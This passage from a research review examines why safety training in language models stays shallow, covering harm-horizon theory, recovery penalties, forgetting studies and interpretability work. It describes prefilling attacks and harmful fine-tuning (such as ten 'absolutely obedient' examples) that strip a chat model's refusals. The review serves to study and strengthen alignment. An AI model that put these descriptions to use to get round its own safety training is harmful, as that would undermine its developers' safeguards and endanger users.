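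This leads to Young's main result. If the first $k$ tokens determine whether a response is harmful, position $k$ is the harm horizon, and the harm gradient is exactly zero at every later position. If the first $k$ tokens almost determine it, the gradient at later positions is small, at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, even with better optimization or more data. This is the strongest formal version of the claim that a behavior's depth depends on which outputs the training signal reaches.

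Analyzing the fixed optimum leads to the same conclusion without using gradients. Beyond the harm horizon, all continuations have the same reward, so they keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

### Whether the opening settles the harm

The theorem requires the opening tokens to determine harm, but an opening such as "Sure, here is" only predicts it. A model could write those words and then decline. Suppose the base model does so 1% of the time, and that declining reduces the harm from 1 to 0. With $\lambda = 6$, declining has a weight of 0.01 and continuing has a weight of $0.99 \times e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$. The optimal model therefore declines 80% of the time after that opening, so the standard objective favors recovery here without a special term for it.

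Chat models often fail to recover in this way, which is why prefilling attacks work. In these attacks, an attacker writes the first few tokens of the model's response and the model continues from there. A possible reason for the failure is that the outer average in Young's formula weights each opening by how often the model itself produces it. If a model starts to comply with harmful requests once in a million responses, a million training samples will include about one from which it can learn to stop. The KL term is weighted the same way, so the rarity of these openings doesn't change the optimum, but it makes training approach it extremely slowly.

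More training therefore cannot help once the harm is done, but where the model could still prevent it, a weak training signal remains. The volume explanation could be right in principle about such cases. In practice, such examples become rarer as the model gets better at refusing from the start, so changing which openings it trains on would be much more efficient. Young also notes that developers usually estimate harm with a reward model, which might have its own harm horizon. A reward model that scored responses mainly on their opening words would remove the later signal even where the model could still prevent real harm.

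### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's remedy is to supply the harmful openings. An added term in the objective takes text from a separate collection of harmful responses and penalizes the model, at each position, for the probability it does not give to recovery tokens such as "Sorry". The penalty at position $t$ has weight $b = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$, where $\mu$ sets its overall strength and $\gamma$, which is at most one, can make it weaker at later positions. If the base model recovers with probability $p_0$, the optimal probability beyond the harm horizon is

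$$P^*(\text{recovery}) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The fraction $p_0/(1-p_0)$ is the odds of recovery, so the penalty adds $b$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^b$. A base probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. With $b = 3$, the odds are multiplied by about 20, to 0.20, a probability of about 0.17. With $b = 6$, they are multiplied by about 403, to 4.07, a probability of about 0.80.

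| Base probability of recovery | After a shift of 3 | After a shift of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

A shift of 3 raises a probability of 0.01 by 0.16 and a probability of 0.5 by 0.45. Young's remark that the same shift raises the smaller probability by much more, in absolute terms, is therefore wrong for a shift of 3. It becomes true only for shifts above about 4.6.

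The shift needed depends heavily on how often the base model already recovers. If it recovers once in a million cases, reaching 50% takes a shift of 13.8. Larger shifts also take the model further from its base distribution. For a base probability of 0.01, a shift of 3 raises recovery to 17% with a KL divergence of 0.33 at one position, while a shift of 6 raises it to 80% with about ten times the divergence, 3.2. Weakening the penalty at later positions reduces the divergence, but with $\mu = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the shift is only 2.3 by the twentieth token and recovery falls to 9%.

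These figures assume that each harmful opening is as common in the model's own responses as in the added collection. Young's appendix corrects for any difference by multiplying $b$ by the opening's frequency in the collection divided by its frequency in the model's responses. For an opening a hundred times as common in the collection, a shift of 3 becomes 300 and recovery is practically certain. A finite network may not be able to reach such an optimum for every opening, and developers may stop training long before it does.

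Even perfect recovery would only be evidence of token depth. Fine-tuning the model on harmful answers changes both the objective and the weights, and Young's theorems do not establish how many steps of it would undo the recovery behavior. Qi and colleagues' extended training gave Llama-2 greater token depth, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model easily.

### What shared weights do to late tokens

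Young also estimates how far each position will move from the base model. When $\lambda$ is small, the KL divergence at position $t$ is at most on the order of $\lambda^2 I_t$, so it should be close to zero where harm information is close to zero. But the derivation gives every position its own parameters, while a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so teaching it to refuse at the first token may also change its output at the fiftieth.

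In an appendix, Young drops the assumption and finds that late positions can move, but in ways uncorrelated with harm. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because expected harm is constant by definition beyond the harm horizon, and a constant is uncorrelated with everything, including a large increase in refusals. So the result cannot rule out that shared weights carry refusal from early positions to late ones. Young also predicts that aligned models will differ from base models at late positions without recovering more often. This does not follow from the theorem, but researchers could test it by measuring both the difference and the recovery rate at each position.

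*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes models that write an assessment, commit to a decision with a single token, and then reply. The divergence produced by safety training is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterward. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. These results fit the idea that training acts where a response's harmfulness is determined, wherever the developer places that point, but they do not show whether the model can recover later.

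Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the prediction. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared an aligned model with its base model at every step of generation and penalized tokens that the base model favored more. This exaggerates whatever difference alignment made. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. If the differences after the attacker's tokens had nothing to do with safety, exaggerating them should not have helped this much. But Young's theory does predict a useful difference before the harm horizon, and the fifth token of a response may still come before that point.

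*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that even its baseline, standard direct preference optimization, lowered the log-probability of unsafe tokens later in the response, at positions 20 to 100, by 3.3 on average. If that is a natural logarithm, those tokens became about 27 times less likely. Direct preference optimization directly lowers the probability of every token in the rejected response of each pair. Young includes this method among those that cannot produce deep alignment, but the covariance formula describes a model learning from its own samples. Training on responses written in advance can provide a training signal on late tokens that the model would almost never reach by itself.

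### Refusals the base model can already finish

The covariance formula also doesn't cover SFT, because SFT imitates given responses and has no harm score. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a different reason why SFT concentrates on early tokens in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a response begins "I cannot help with", the base model can complete the refusal without any safety training. The loss on the remaining tokens is already low, so their gradients are small and most of the learning happens at the start.

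Lyu and colleagues call this tendency to continue in the same way autoregressive consistency. They assume that, after some position $t_c$, the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of the predicted probabilities at each later position must then be smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. If $\epsilon = 0.02$, the gradient must be smaller than $0.2C$.

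To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but leveled off at around 0.5. They rightly consider this high for open-ended text and describe it as support for a softer version of their assumption. The mathematics does not carry over as easily, because with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the limit is $C$, which is no stricter than the limit for any prediction.

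The limits for individual tokens also add up over a long response. Even with $\epsilon = 0.02$, the combined limit for fifty later tokens is about $10C$, so long refusals could still produce a substantial signal from their later tokens. The proof also gives no minimum for the early tokens' contribution, so it does not establish that they dominate the total.

The main theorem extends the argument from one step to many and concludes that predictions for late tokens stay close to the base model's. However, it requires the learning rate to halve whenever the number of steps doubles, so the total distance the weights can move stays the same. The theorem therefore covers only a limited amount of training. It supports the view that the objective produces shallow alignment, but leaves open whether a longer run at the same learning rate would overcome it by changing predictions for late tokens.

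Lyu and colleagues' account concerns the new computation an objective requires, whereas Young's concerns how far into a response the objective's gradient reaches. They make different predictions about a refusal that explains, in detail and in unusual words, why a particular request is dangerous. Lyu and colleagues' account predicts strong gradients throughout the refusal, because the base model would have given those words low probability. Young's predicts no harm gradient once the response is committed to a refusal. Huang and colleagues found that varied safe answers withstand fine-tuning better than stock refusals. This fits Lyu and colleagues' account somewhat better, although the study did not measure token depth.

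Bach and colleagues attribute the same pattern to next-token prediction itself. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients, and that early tokens influence every later prediction, so more terms of the loss contribute to the updates of the parameters behind them. They offer no theorem for this. In their measurements, the KL divergence between aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B falls from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 near the twentieth token. Young's and Lyu's accounts would predict roughly the same decline.

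Bach and colleagues also count "base-favored" tokens, those the base model finds more likely than the aligned model does. On harmful prompts, the count falls from about 45 at the earliest positions to about 35 after position 15. They take these tokens as a sign of incomplete safety learning, but any two models that differ will each favor some tokens, because probabilities sum to one. Most of the tokens they found were punctuation and formatting.

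Pretraining is a more basic problem for this account. It uses the same token-by-token loss, with the same long contexts and the same influence of early tokens on later ones, yet models learn from it to write coherently for thousands of tokens. The structure of the loss therefore cannot be enough to make learning shallow. The safety data, or what the model has to do to fit them, must also contribute.

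### Circuit efficiency and ungrokking

An argument about weights comes from research on much smaller networks. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. The main task was addition modulo 113, in which the network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ such questions.

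The networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, the total loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{prediction}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Varma and colleagues use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers. A network can fit its training data with a circuit that memorizes each answer or with one that carries out the general rule. Both can be completely accurate on the training set, so the penalty on large weights determines the outcome. It favors the more efficient circuit, the one that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights.

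The circuit that learns the rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are, while the circuit that memorizes needs larger weights with each example added. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on enough real data to learn the rule. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the others did not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits need equally large weights. If the rule needed weights with a total size of 100 and each memorized example added 0.1, to take made-up numbers, the critical size would be 1,000 examples. Weight decay favors the rule when the dataset is larger than the critical size and memorization when it is smaller.

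This led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. They trained networks on all 12,769 examples until the networks generalized perfectly, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 examples. With small enough subsets, accuracy on the other examples fell almost to zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. The subset size at which it happened barely changed with the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, since any amount of decay favors the circuit that needs smaller weights. They saw similar collapses in many of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tried.

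The later training contained nothing that contradicted the rule, but it left out most of the examples that had made the rule an efficient way to satisfy the objective. This is closer to benign fine-tuning, which usually omits harmful requests altogether, than to training on harmful answers. The result also goes against the simplest volume explanation, because complete mastery of the full dataset did not protect the rule. The rule's survival depended on whether it was still the most efficient way to satisfy the current objective on the current data. The number of distinct examples in the later dataset also mattered, so the result counts against the importance of past training volume, but not of every kind of volume.

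Past training did leave some protection. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule kept the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. They also settled at a lower training loss than networks with a random start, so the same objective and data could lead to different solutions depending on where training began. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. A supporter of the volume explanation could fairly cite this as evidence that earlier training has lasting effects, though the experiment does not show whether the length or the content of that training was responsible.

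The theory may not apply directly to chat models. The experiments used one-layer transformers, and the explanation depends on weight decay, even though other researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues also expect large models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, so a sharp switch between two of them is unlikely.

Weight decay is also too slow to explain the quickest safety failures, such as the six steps that broke Llama-2's refusals. At the settings Varma and colleagues used, weight decay alone shrinks a weight by 0.1% per step, or about 63% over 1,000 steps, and their runs on the additional tasks continued for 100,000 steps after the data shrank. Fine-tuning a language model with a learning rate of 0.00002 and weight decay of 0.1 would shrink a weight by only about 0.2% over 1,000 steps. If weight decay matters for safety, it is more likely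 to do so in long later stages, such as extended reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, when nothing in the training data reinforces refusal.

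## Studies of forgetting and overwriting

Ordinary gradient steps can erase a behavior long before weight decay has much effect. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. If the amount of training determines how deeply a behavior is embedded, heavily trained knowledge should resist forgetting, and refusals should be fragile because they received so little training. Experiments on language models give this only limited support. Some memories survive a great deal of later training, but their survival depends heavily on what the later data contain.

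### How later training does damage

Let $L$ be the average loss on the old data, and suppose that later training moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$. For a small change,

$$L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) \approx g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the old loss and $H$ is its curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A model that has finished learning the old data is near a minimum, where $g$ is close to zero, so only the curvature term remains. For a single weight, the loss rises by half the change squared, multiplied by the curvature. Moving a weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but only by 0.005 if the curvature is 1. Moving it twice as far does four times the damage.

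Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, uses this formula to protect old skills. It estimates the curvature $F_i$ for each weight on the old task, then adds a penalty to the loss on the new one:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the weight's value after training on the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to weights that matter to the old task and leaves the others free to change as the model learns the new one.

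The formula doesn't automatically protect knowledge that came from a large dataset. $L$ is an average, so showing the model the same examples ten times doesn't change the curvature of $L$ at a given point. The total loss over ten times as many examples would have ten times the curvature, and a network that kept minimizing that total alongside the new loss would retain the old knowledge more firmly. Ji and colleagues' idealized compressor does something like this, because it handles all the data at once. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the new loss, so the size of the old dataset can matter only through its effect on the weights at the start of fine-tuning.

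Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, use the gradient term instead. They offer the intuition that one small step on new data raises the old loss if the old and new gradients point in opposing directions. They trained the model on the old facts until the loss was almost zero, so the old gradient $g$ would have been tiny when the new training began. The intuition therefore fits later steps better than the first ones.

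### Why extra practice adds less and less

A model with a single weight $w$ shows why more practice may add little depth. Suppose it answers correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, which makes it a case of logistic regression. Suppose also that the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weight gets every example right. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, and once $w$ is large, its slope is about $-e^{-w}$. With a step size of one,

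$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx e^{-w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \approx \log t.$$

After 1,000 steps $w$ is about 6.9, and after 1,000,000 it is about 13.8. Training a thousand times longer only doubles the weight, because the error that drives learning shrinks as the model improves.

If the same model is then trained on the opposite answer, it gives high probability to the wrong answer on every example, so the slope is close to one and each step lowers $w$ by almost one. Eight opposing steps bring the probability of the original answer below 50% if the model was first trained for 1,000 steps, and fifteen are enough if it was trained for 1,000,000.

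Increasing training from 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps only doubles the distance to failure in this model, which is far less protection than one would infer from the curvature formula. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, so it falls from about 0.001 to 0.000001. The extra training makes tiny changes a thousand times less harmful, but the formula holds only for small changes.

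Language models differ from this example in several ways. Ordinary text is not separable, since many next words are possible, so the weights can settle at finite values where more training on the same data has no effect. Refusing an obviously dangerous request is closer to the separable case. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW enlarge small gradients, so weights may grow faster than logarithmically. A model may also learn something from new examples that it would not learn from repeated ones. The argument is therefore compatible with a weak version of the volume explanation, in which more training always embeds a behavior more deeply, but soon only very slightly.

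### Memories after 100,000 updates

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) tested how long models remember text they have seen one to three times. The main study set contained 600 sentences from recent blog posts, and other sets contained random words or scrambled characters. Orhan tested recall by giving a model the first half of an item and scoring how well it completed the rest. The recognition test checked whether the model's loss was lower on the studied item than on an unseen one.

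After three exposures, most of the 19 models recalled ordinary sentences almost perfectly, and the best also did well on random material. Orhan then trained one of them, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on news sentences. Recall fell steeply over about the first ten updates, reaching chance for random words and strings. Recall of ordinary sentences then declined slowly and was still above chance after 100,000 updates, when the model could complete some of them almost perfectly.

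Every item had the same number of exposures, so exposure count cannot explain the difference. The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that depth depends on how much new computation a task requires, because a random string gives the model far more to learn than a predictable English sentence, yet the model forgot the string faster. One possible reason is that the news text continued to train the model's English, which helps it complete ordinary sentences but not random strings.

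Orhan repeated the experiments on a copy of GPT-J trained from scratch on only 143 million tokens, compared with 402 billion for the original. The study sentences therefore made up a roughly 2,800 times larger share of the copy's training. The copy's retention curves had much the same shape as the original's, though it should have remembered the sentences much longer if share determined depth. The copy also trained with smaller batches and shorter contexts, so share was not the only difference between the two, but the result shows that a huge difference in share need not produce a large difference in retention.

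GPT-J's recognition held up much better than its recall. It could still distinguish studied random words from unstudied ones after it could no longer complete them.

### Narrow and repetitive later data

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, measured the loss of much older knowledge. They took T5, a 737-million-parameter model pretrained on web text and Wikipedia, and trained it further on recent news. Before and after this training, they had it fill in blanks in statements of facts that should not change, such as a person's birthplace.

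| Later training data | Passes | Steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.17% |
| Full news corpus | 4 | 25,000 | 12.89% |
| One-tenth of the corpus | 8 | 5,000 | 11.86% |
| Earlier articles from that tenth | 8 | 2,500 | 9.68% |

Training on the full corpus used about 673 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the roughly one trillion used in pretraining, and nearly halved the score. Training on the smallest corpus lowered the score the most, with a tenth as many steps. Jang and colleagues attribute the greater loss to repetition, which could explain why the model forgot more over eight passes than over four. But the model made eight passes over both of the smaller corpora, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference between 11.86% and 9.68%. The smallest corpus was also the narrowest, which might have mattered as much.

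Some of the drop in score may reflect a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. The test accepted only exact matches, so a model would lose points for facts it could still supply in another form.

Chen and colleagues taught models 2,000 unfamiliar facts until the models answered every question correctly, then trained them on something else. For obscure facts from a question set called PopQA, accuracy fell to an average of 47.0% after the models learned other facts, and to 58.4% after they were trained on chat, code or mathematics. For random pairs of character strings, it fell further, to 13.5% and 38.9% respectively.

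These averages hide large differences between similar tasks. After models learned trivia questions, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, cut their accuracy on the trivia to 9.4%. Training on MATH, a set of competition problems, left it at 87.6%, even though the original trivia training was identical. The amount of training on the trivia is therefore a poor predictor of how much the models will retain, and so is the general subject of the later task.

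### Separating earlier training from later training

Most studies of forgetting cannot separate the effect of how a model learned something from the effect of its later training. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, varied the two separately. They taught Qwen3-4B invented facts one at a time, such as that there is a metal that melts when cooled. The training for a fact either repeated the same statement in two formats or used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences of the fact.

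When O'Neill and colleagues taught the model twenty facts by repetition, it correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. When they used varied examples instead, it correctly answered 46%. To find the cause, they taught one fact by repetition or with varied examples, then taught ten more in either format. They repeated this for 24 starting facts. The table gives accuracy on the starting fact.

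| Starting fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the later examples raised accuracy by 37.6 percentage points on average. Varying the examples for the starting fact had no clear effect, changing accuracy by −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). The experiment varied the format of the original training but not its amount, so the amount could still matter. It does show that a fact's survival can depend almost entirely on later, unrelated training.

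The varied examples may have worked only because they moved the weights less. O'Neill and colleagues note that 24 steps on one repeated sentence produce a larger net change than 24 steps on varied examples, and they did not control for this. A change twice as large would do four times the damage, according to the curvature formula. They also tried to reduce interference by making successive updates closer to perpendicular, but saw no clear improvement.

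The training method also affected retention. In distillation, a model learns to imitate another copy of itself, here one that had the new fact in its prompt. After twenty rounds, accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the copy wrote the practice answers and 27% to 31% when the model wrote its own. All these conditions used the same 24 prompts per fact, so the form of the training signal mattered. SFT on the varied examples still did better, at 46%.

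### Longer pretraining can make models more fragile

Longer pretraining can make small models easier to disturb with fine-tuning, so more training does not always protect what a model knows. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks.

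In one study, researchers pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise worsened its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Lowering the learning rate sometimes prevented the damage, but it could also leave the model worse at the new task.

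Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning the $n$th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, improves the network but also gives noise another direction in which to do damage. With $d$ dimensions and noise of variance $\gamma^2$, adding the feature changes the loss of the disturbed network by at least

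$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, a feature of strength 0.8 can still reduce the loss, but a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. On this account, the network as a whole becomes more fragile because it has learned more fine detail, but its strongest, earliest features do not necessarily become easier to remove.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, question whether the number of tokens causes catastrophic overtraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. In simple forms of gradient descent, sharpness, the loss's largest curvature, tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Cutting $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises that limit from 2,000 to 20,000, so the same later change to the weights can do much more damage.

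Rofin and colleagues studied models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the learning rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3. Billions of extra tokens at a constant learning rate therefore had little effect by themselves, though the researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

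Springer and colleagues had partly addressed this possibility by lowering the learning rate to zero in all their small models, regardless of token budget, and sensitivity still grew with training. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. Scale also matters, since they did not see the harmful effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

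Either account could help explain why alignment reversed faster in the later TinyLlama checkpoints that Ji and colleagues tested, without assuming that models are pulled back toward their pretraining data. Neither predicts that safety behavior will be especially fragile, because a model that is more sensitive to later changes should lose general skills as well as refusals more easily.

Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters to the same training loss and found that higher learning rates left them with worse general skills. Larger steps changed the models' internal representations more for each unit of progress on the new task. Two fine-tuning runs with the same data and final loss can therefore lead researchers to different conclusions about how deeply the old knowledge was embedded.

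### Lost knowledge and lost access

A model may fail a test because later training destroyed what it had learned, or because it no longer uses what it learned to answer the question. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that much apparent forgetting is the second kind. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then taught it facts about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps.

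To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained the damaged model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model damaged by 150 steps of new training, and to 96% for the model damaged by the full period. The retraining contained no answers to the test questions, so the facts must still have been in the weights, and the model had lost the habit of retrieving them in the required form.

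The number of training steps cannot explain why the facts survived while the question-answering habit collapsed in 150 steps, since the facts took 80,000 steps to teach and the habit took 62,500. But the learning rate was 200 times higher when the model learned the facts, so similar numbers of steps did not mean similar amounts of weight change. The result fits the view that a habit is shallow if it only connects a question to knowledge the model already has, but does not prove that this is why the habit collapsed.

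O'Neill and colleagues found traces of forgotten facts by a different method. They measured how much the log-probability of a statement of each fact rose when the model learned it. In 54 cases where a model trained by repetition later failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of that increase remained. About 69% of the wrong answers gave the fact the model had learned most recently, so newer learning seems to have crowded out the old answer without erasing it. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the model could recover the facts.

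Zheng and colleagues report a similar result for refusals. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that told it to be an absolutely obedient assistant reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. The test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse nearly everything would also score well. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a base model trained on the same ten refusals. Without one, we can't tell whether the score recovered quickly because some safety training survived or because ten examples are enough to teach refusal to a model without that training.

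### The rehearsal confound

Grammar and common facts rarely disappear when a developer fine-tunes a model, while refusals often do. The model learned grammar from trillions of tokens, but it also keeps practicing grammar during fine-tuning, because almost any text uses it. Much of that text repeats common facts too. Most fine-tuning data contain no dangerous requests, so the model gets no practice at refusing them. The difference in forgetting could therefore come from the amount of past training, the amount of later rehearsal, or both.

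The one-weight model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that unrelated training lowers $w$ by 0.0001 at every step, a made-up figure. Without rehearsal, a behavior with 1,000 steps of practice falls to 50% after about 69,000 steps, and one with 1,000,000 steps of practice after about 138,000. If one example in a hundred rehearses the behavior, $w$ stops falling at about 4.6 for both behaviors, where the model is still right 99% of the time.

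Rehearsal, which mixes old data into later training, can greatly reduce forgetting. In Zheng and colleagues' study, accuracy on the original questions was 11% after ordinary training on the new people. Elastic weight consolidation raised it to 13% at best, while mixing in 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%. Jang and colleagues mixed some of T5's pretraining data into the later training. This raised the score from 9.68% to 16.13% with the smallest news corpus, but only from 12.89% to 13.92% with the full corpus. This rehearsal was weak because a random sample of web text is unlikely to contain most of the facts on the test.

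Rehearsal can work without repeating the old material. Chen and colleagues trained models on random character pairs and then on new facts. Mixing random words into the first stage and general text into the second raised accuracy on the pairs from 13.5% to 53.2%, while replaying 10% of the pairs during the second stage raised it to 41.6%. The added text made both stages longer, so volume may have contributed. But adding general text to the first stage alone lowered accuracy to 8.4%, so the effect of extra training depended on its content.

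The best evidence that rehearsal is not a complete explanation comes from Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people. The later training contained nothing about the original 100,000 people, yet 96% of what the model had known about them was recoverable. Heavy early training may have protected those facts, as the volume explanation predicts. The later training also used a very low learning rate, so it may not have changed the weights enough to destroy the facts.

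A fairer test would be to train a model on several behaviors for different amounts of time, then rehearse only some of them during later training. The amount of training would matter if the unrehearsed behaviors lasted longer in proportion to their original training, rather than all failing at about the same point. O'Neill and colleagues' design comes closest, but it would need to vary how long the model trained on the starting fact.

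### From facts to refusals

These studies are limited as evidence about safety because a refusal differs from a fact. A model can forget the answer to one factual question while remembering thousands of others, but refusal has to work across an open-ended range of requests, including many that the training never covered. If all those refusals depend on the same small connection in the network, one update could weaken them all. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the habit of answering questions collapsed, rather than the knowledge of facts about invented people, and that habit is the better analogy for refusal. Implanted beliefs, such as those Slocum and colleagues studied, are a mixed case because a model can apply one in its reasoning and reject it when asked.

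An informal 2026 experiment gave a small transformer both a refusal and an ordinary skill, then trained it on an unrelated task. The skill deteriorated within 10 to 20 steps, while the refusal lasted 210, 2,000 and 300 steps in three nearly identical runs. In chat models, refusals usually deteriorate before skills do. The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems because it tested only one hand-built refusal in three runs, and the refusal's duration varied about tenfold between them.

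Findings about competition between responses may apply more directly to refusals. When O'Neill and colleagues' models forgot a fact, they usually gave the newest one instead. A refusal competes mainly with a helpful answer, which ordinary instruction data train a model to give. Benign fine-tuning may therefore weaken refusals both by leaving them unrehearsed and by strengthening the response that replaces them. More safety training before fine-tuning would not remove either problem.

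## Evidence from inside the networks

Interpretability research examines the network itself, whereas studies of forgetting compare a model's answers before and after further training. Interpretability research can therefore test the idea that refusal is easy to remove because it is only a small mechanism controlling whether the model uses abilities it already has. Researchers have found such mechanisms in toy models and chat models. It is harder to show that a mechanism is fragile because it is small, or that it stayed small because of the training objective rather than because training was brief.

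### A wrapper over an ability the model keeps

The clearest demonstration comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to answer questions about strings of letters, such as how often "a" occurs, then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could answer correctly by counting "a" as before and adding one.

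Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a thin transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an ability the model keeps. They fine-tuned a model to count "b" in strings, which it had rarely done in pretraining. When the model could get all the fine-tuning data right by adjusting its old answer, it scored 100% on new strings where this shortcut worked and 1.6% on strings where it did not. When the shortcut worked on only half the data, the same model scored 99.9% on strings where it did not work. Both runs took 10,000 steps, so the data determined whether the model learned to count "b" or only to adjust its old answer.

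The old ability to count "a" remained under the wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model count "a" well again, and a simple classifier could read the number of "a"s from the model's internal signals. When Jain and colleagues retrained the models to count "a", those with plenty of pretraining practice on "b" recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had first learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The wrappers were clearest in the models with little practice, whose advantage over the comparison model was fairly modest.

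The ability could also return without any retraining. In another version, the model learned three commands for counting, and Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to count "b" with one of them. If pretraining had included enough examples with "b", the other two commands still produced perfect counts of "a". The fine-tuning had a limited effect partly because it covered only one of the three commands.

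A 91-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories gave similar results. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, then retrained it on stories that all had twists. In one version of the experiment, 12% of its stories had twists before retraining, the same as for a control model pretrained on stories without twists. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% of its stories had twists, compared with 31% of the control's. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps is four stories.

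### How pretraining and learning rate changed the result

Jain and colleagues also varied the share of pretraining questions about each letter and the length of pretraining. The table shows models they fine-tuned for 10,000 steps to count "b", at the same learning rate and with no shortcut in the data. Before fine-tuning, every model counted "a" with at least 99.8% accuracy.

| Pretraining questions about "b" | Pretraining steps | Accuracy on "b" before fine-tuning | Accuracy on "a" after fine-tuning |
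|---|---|---|---|
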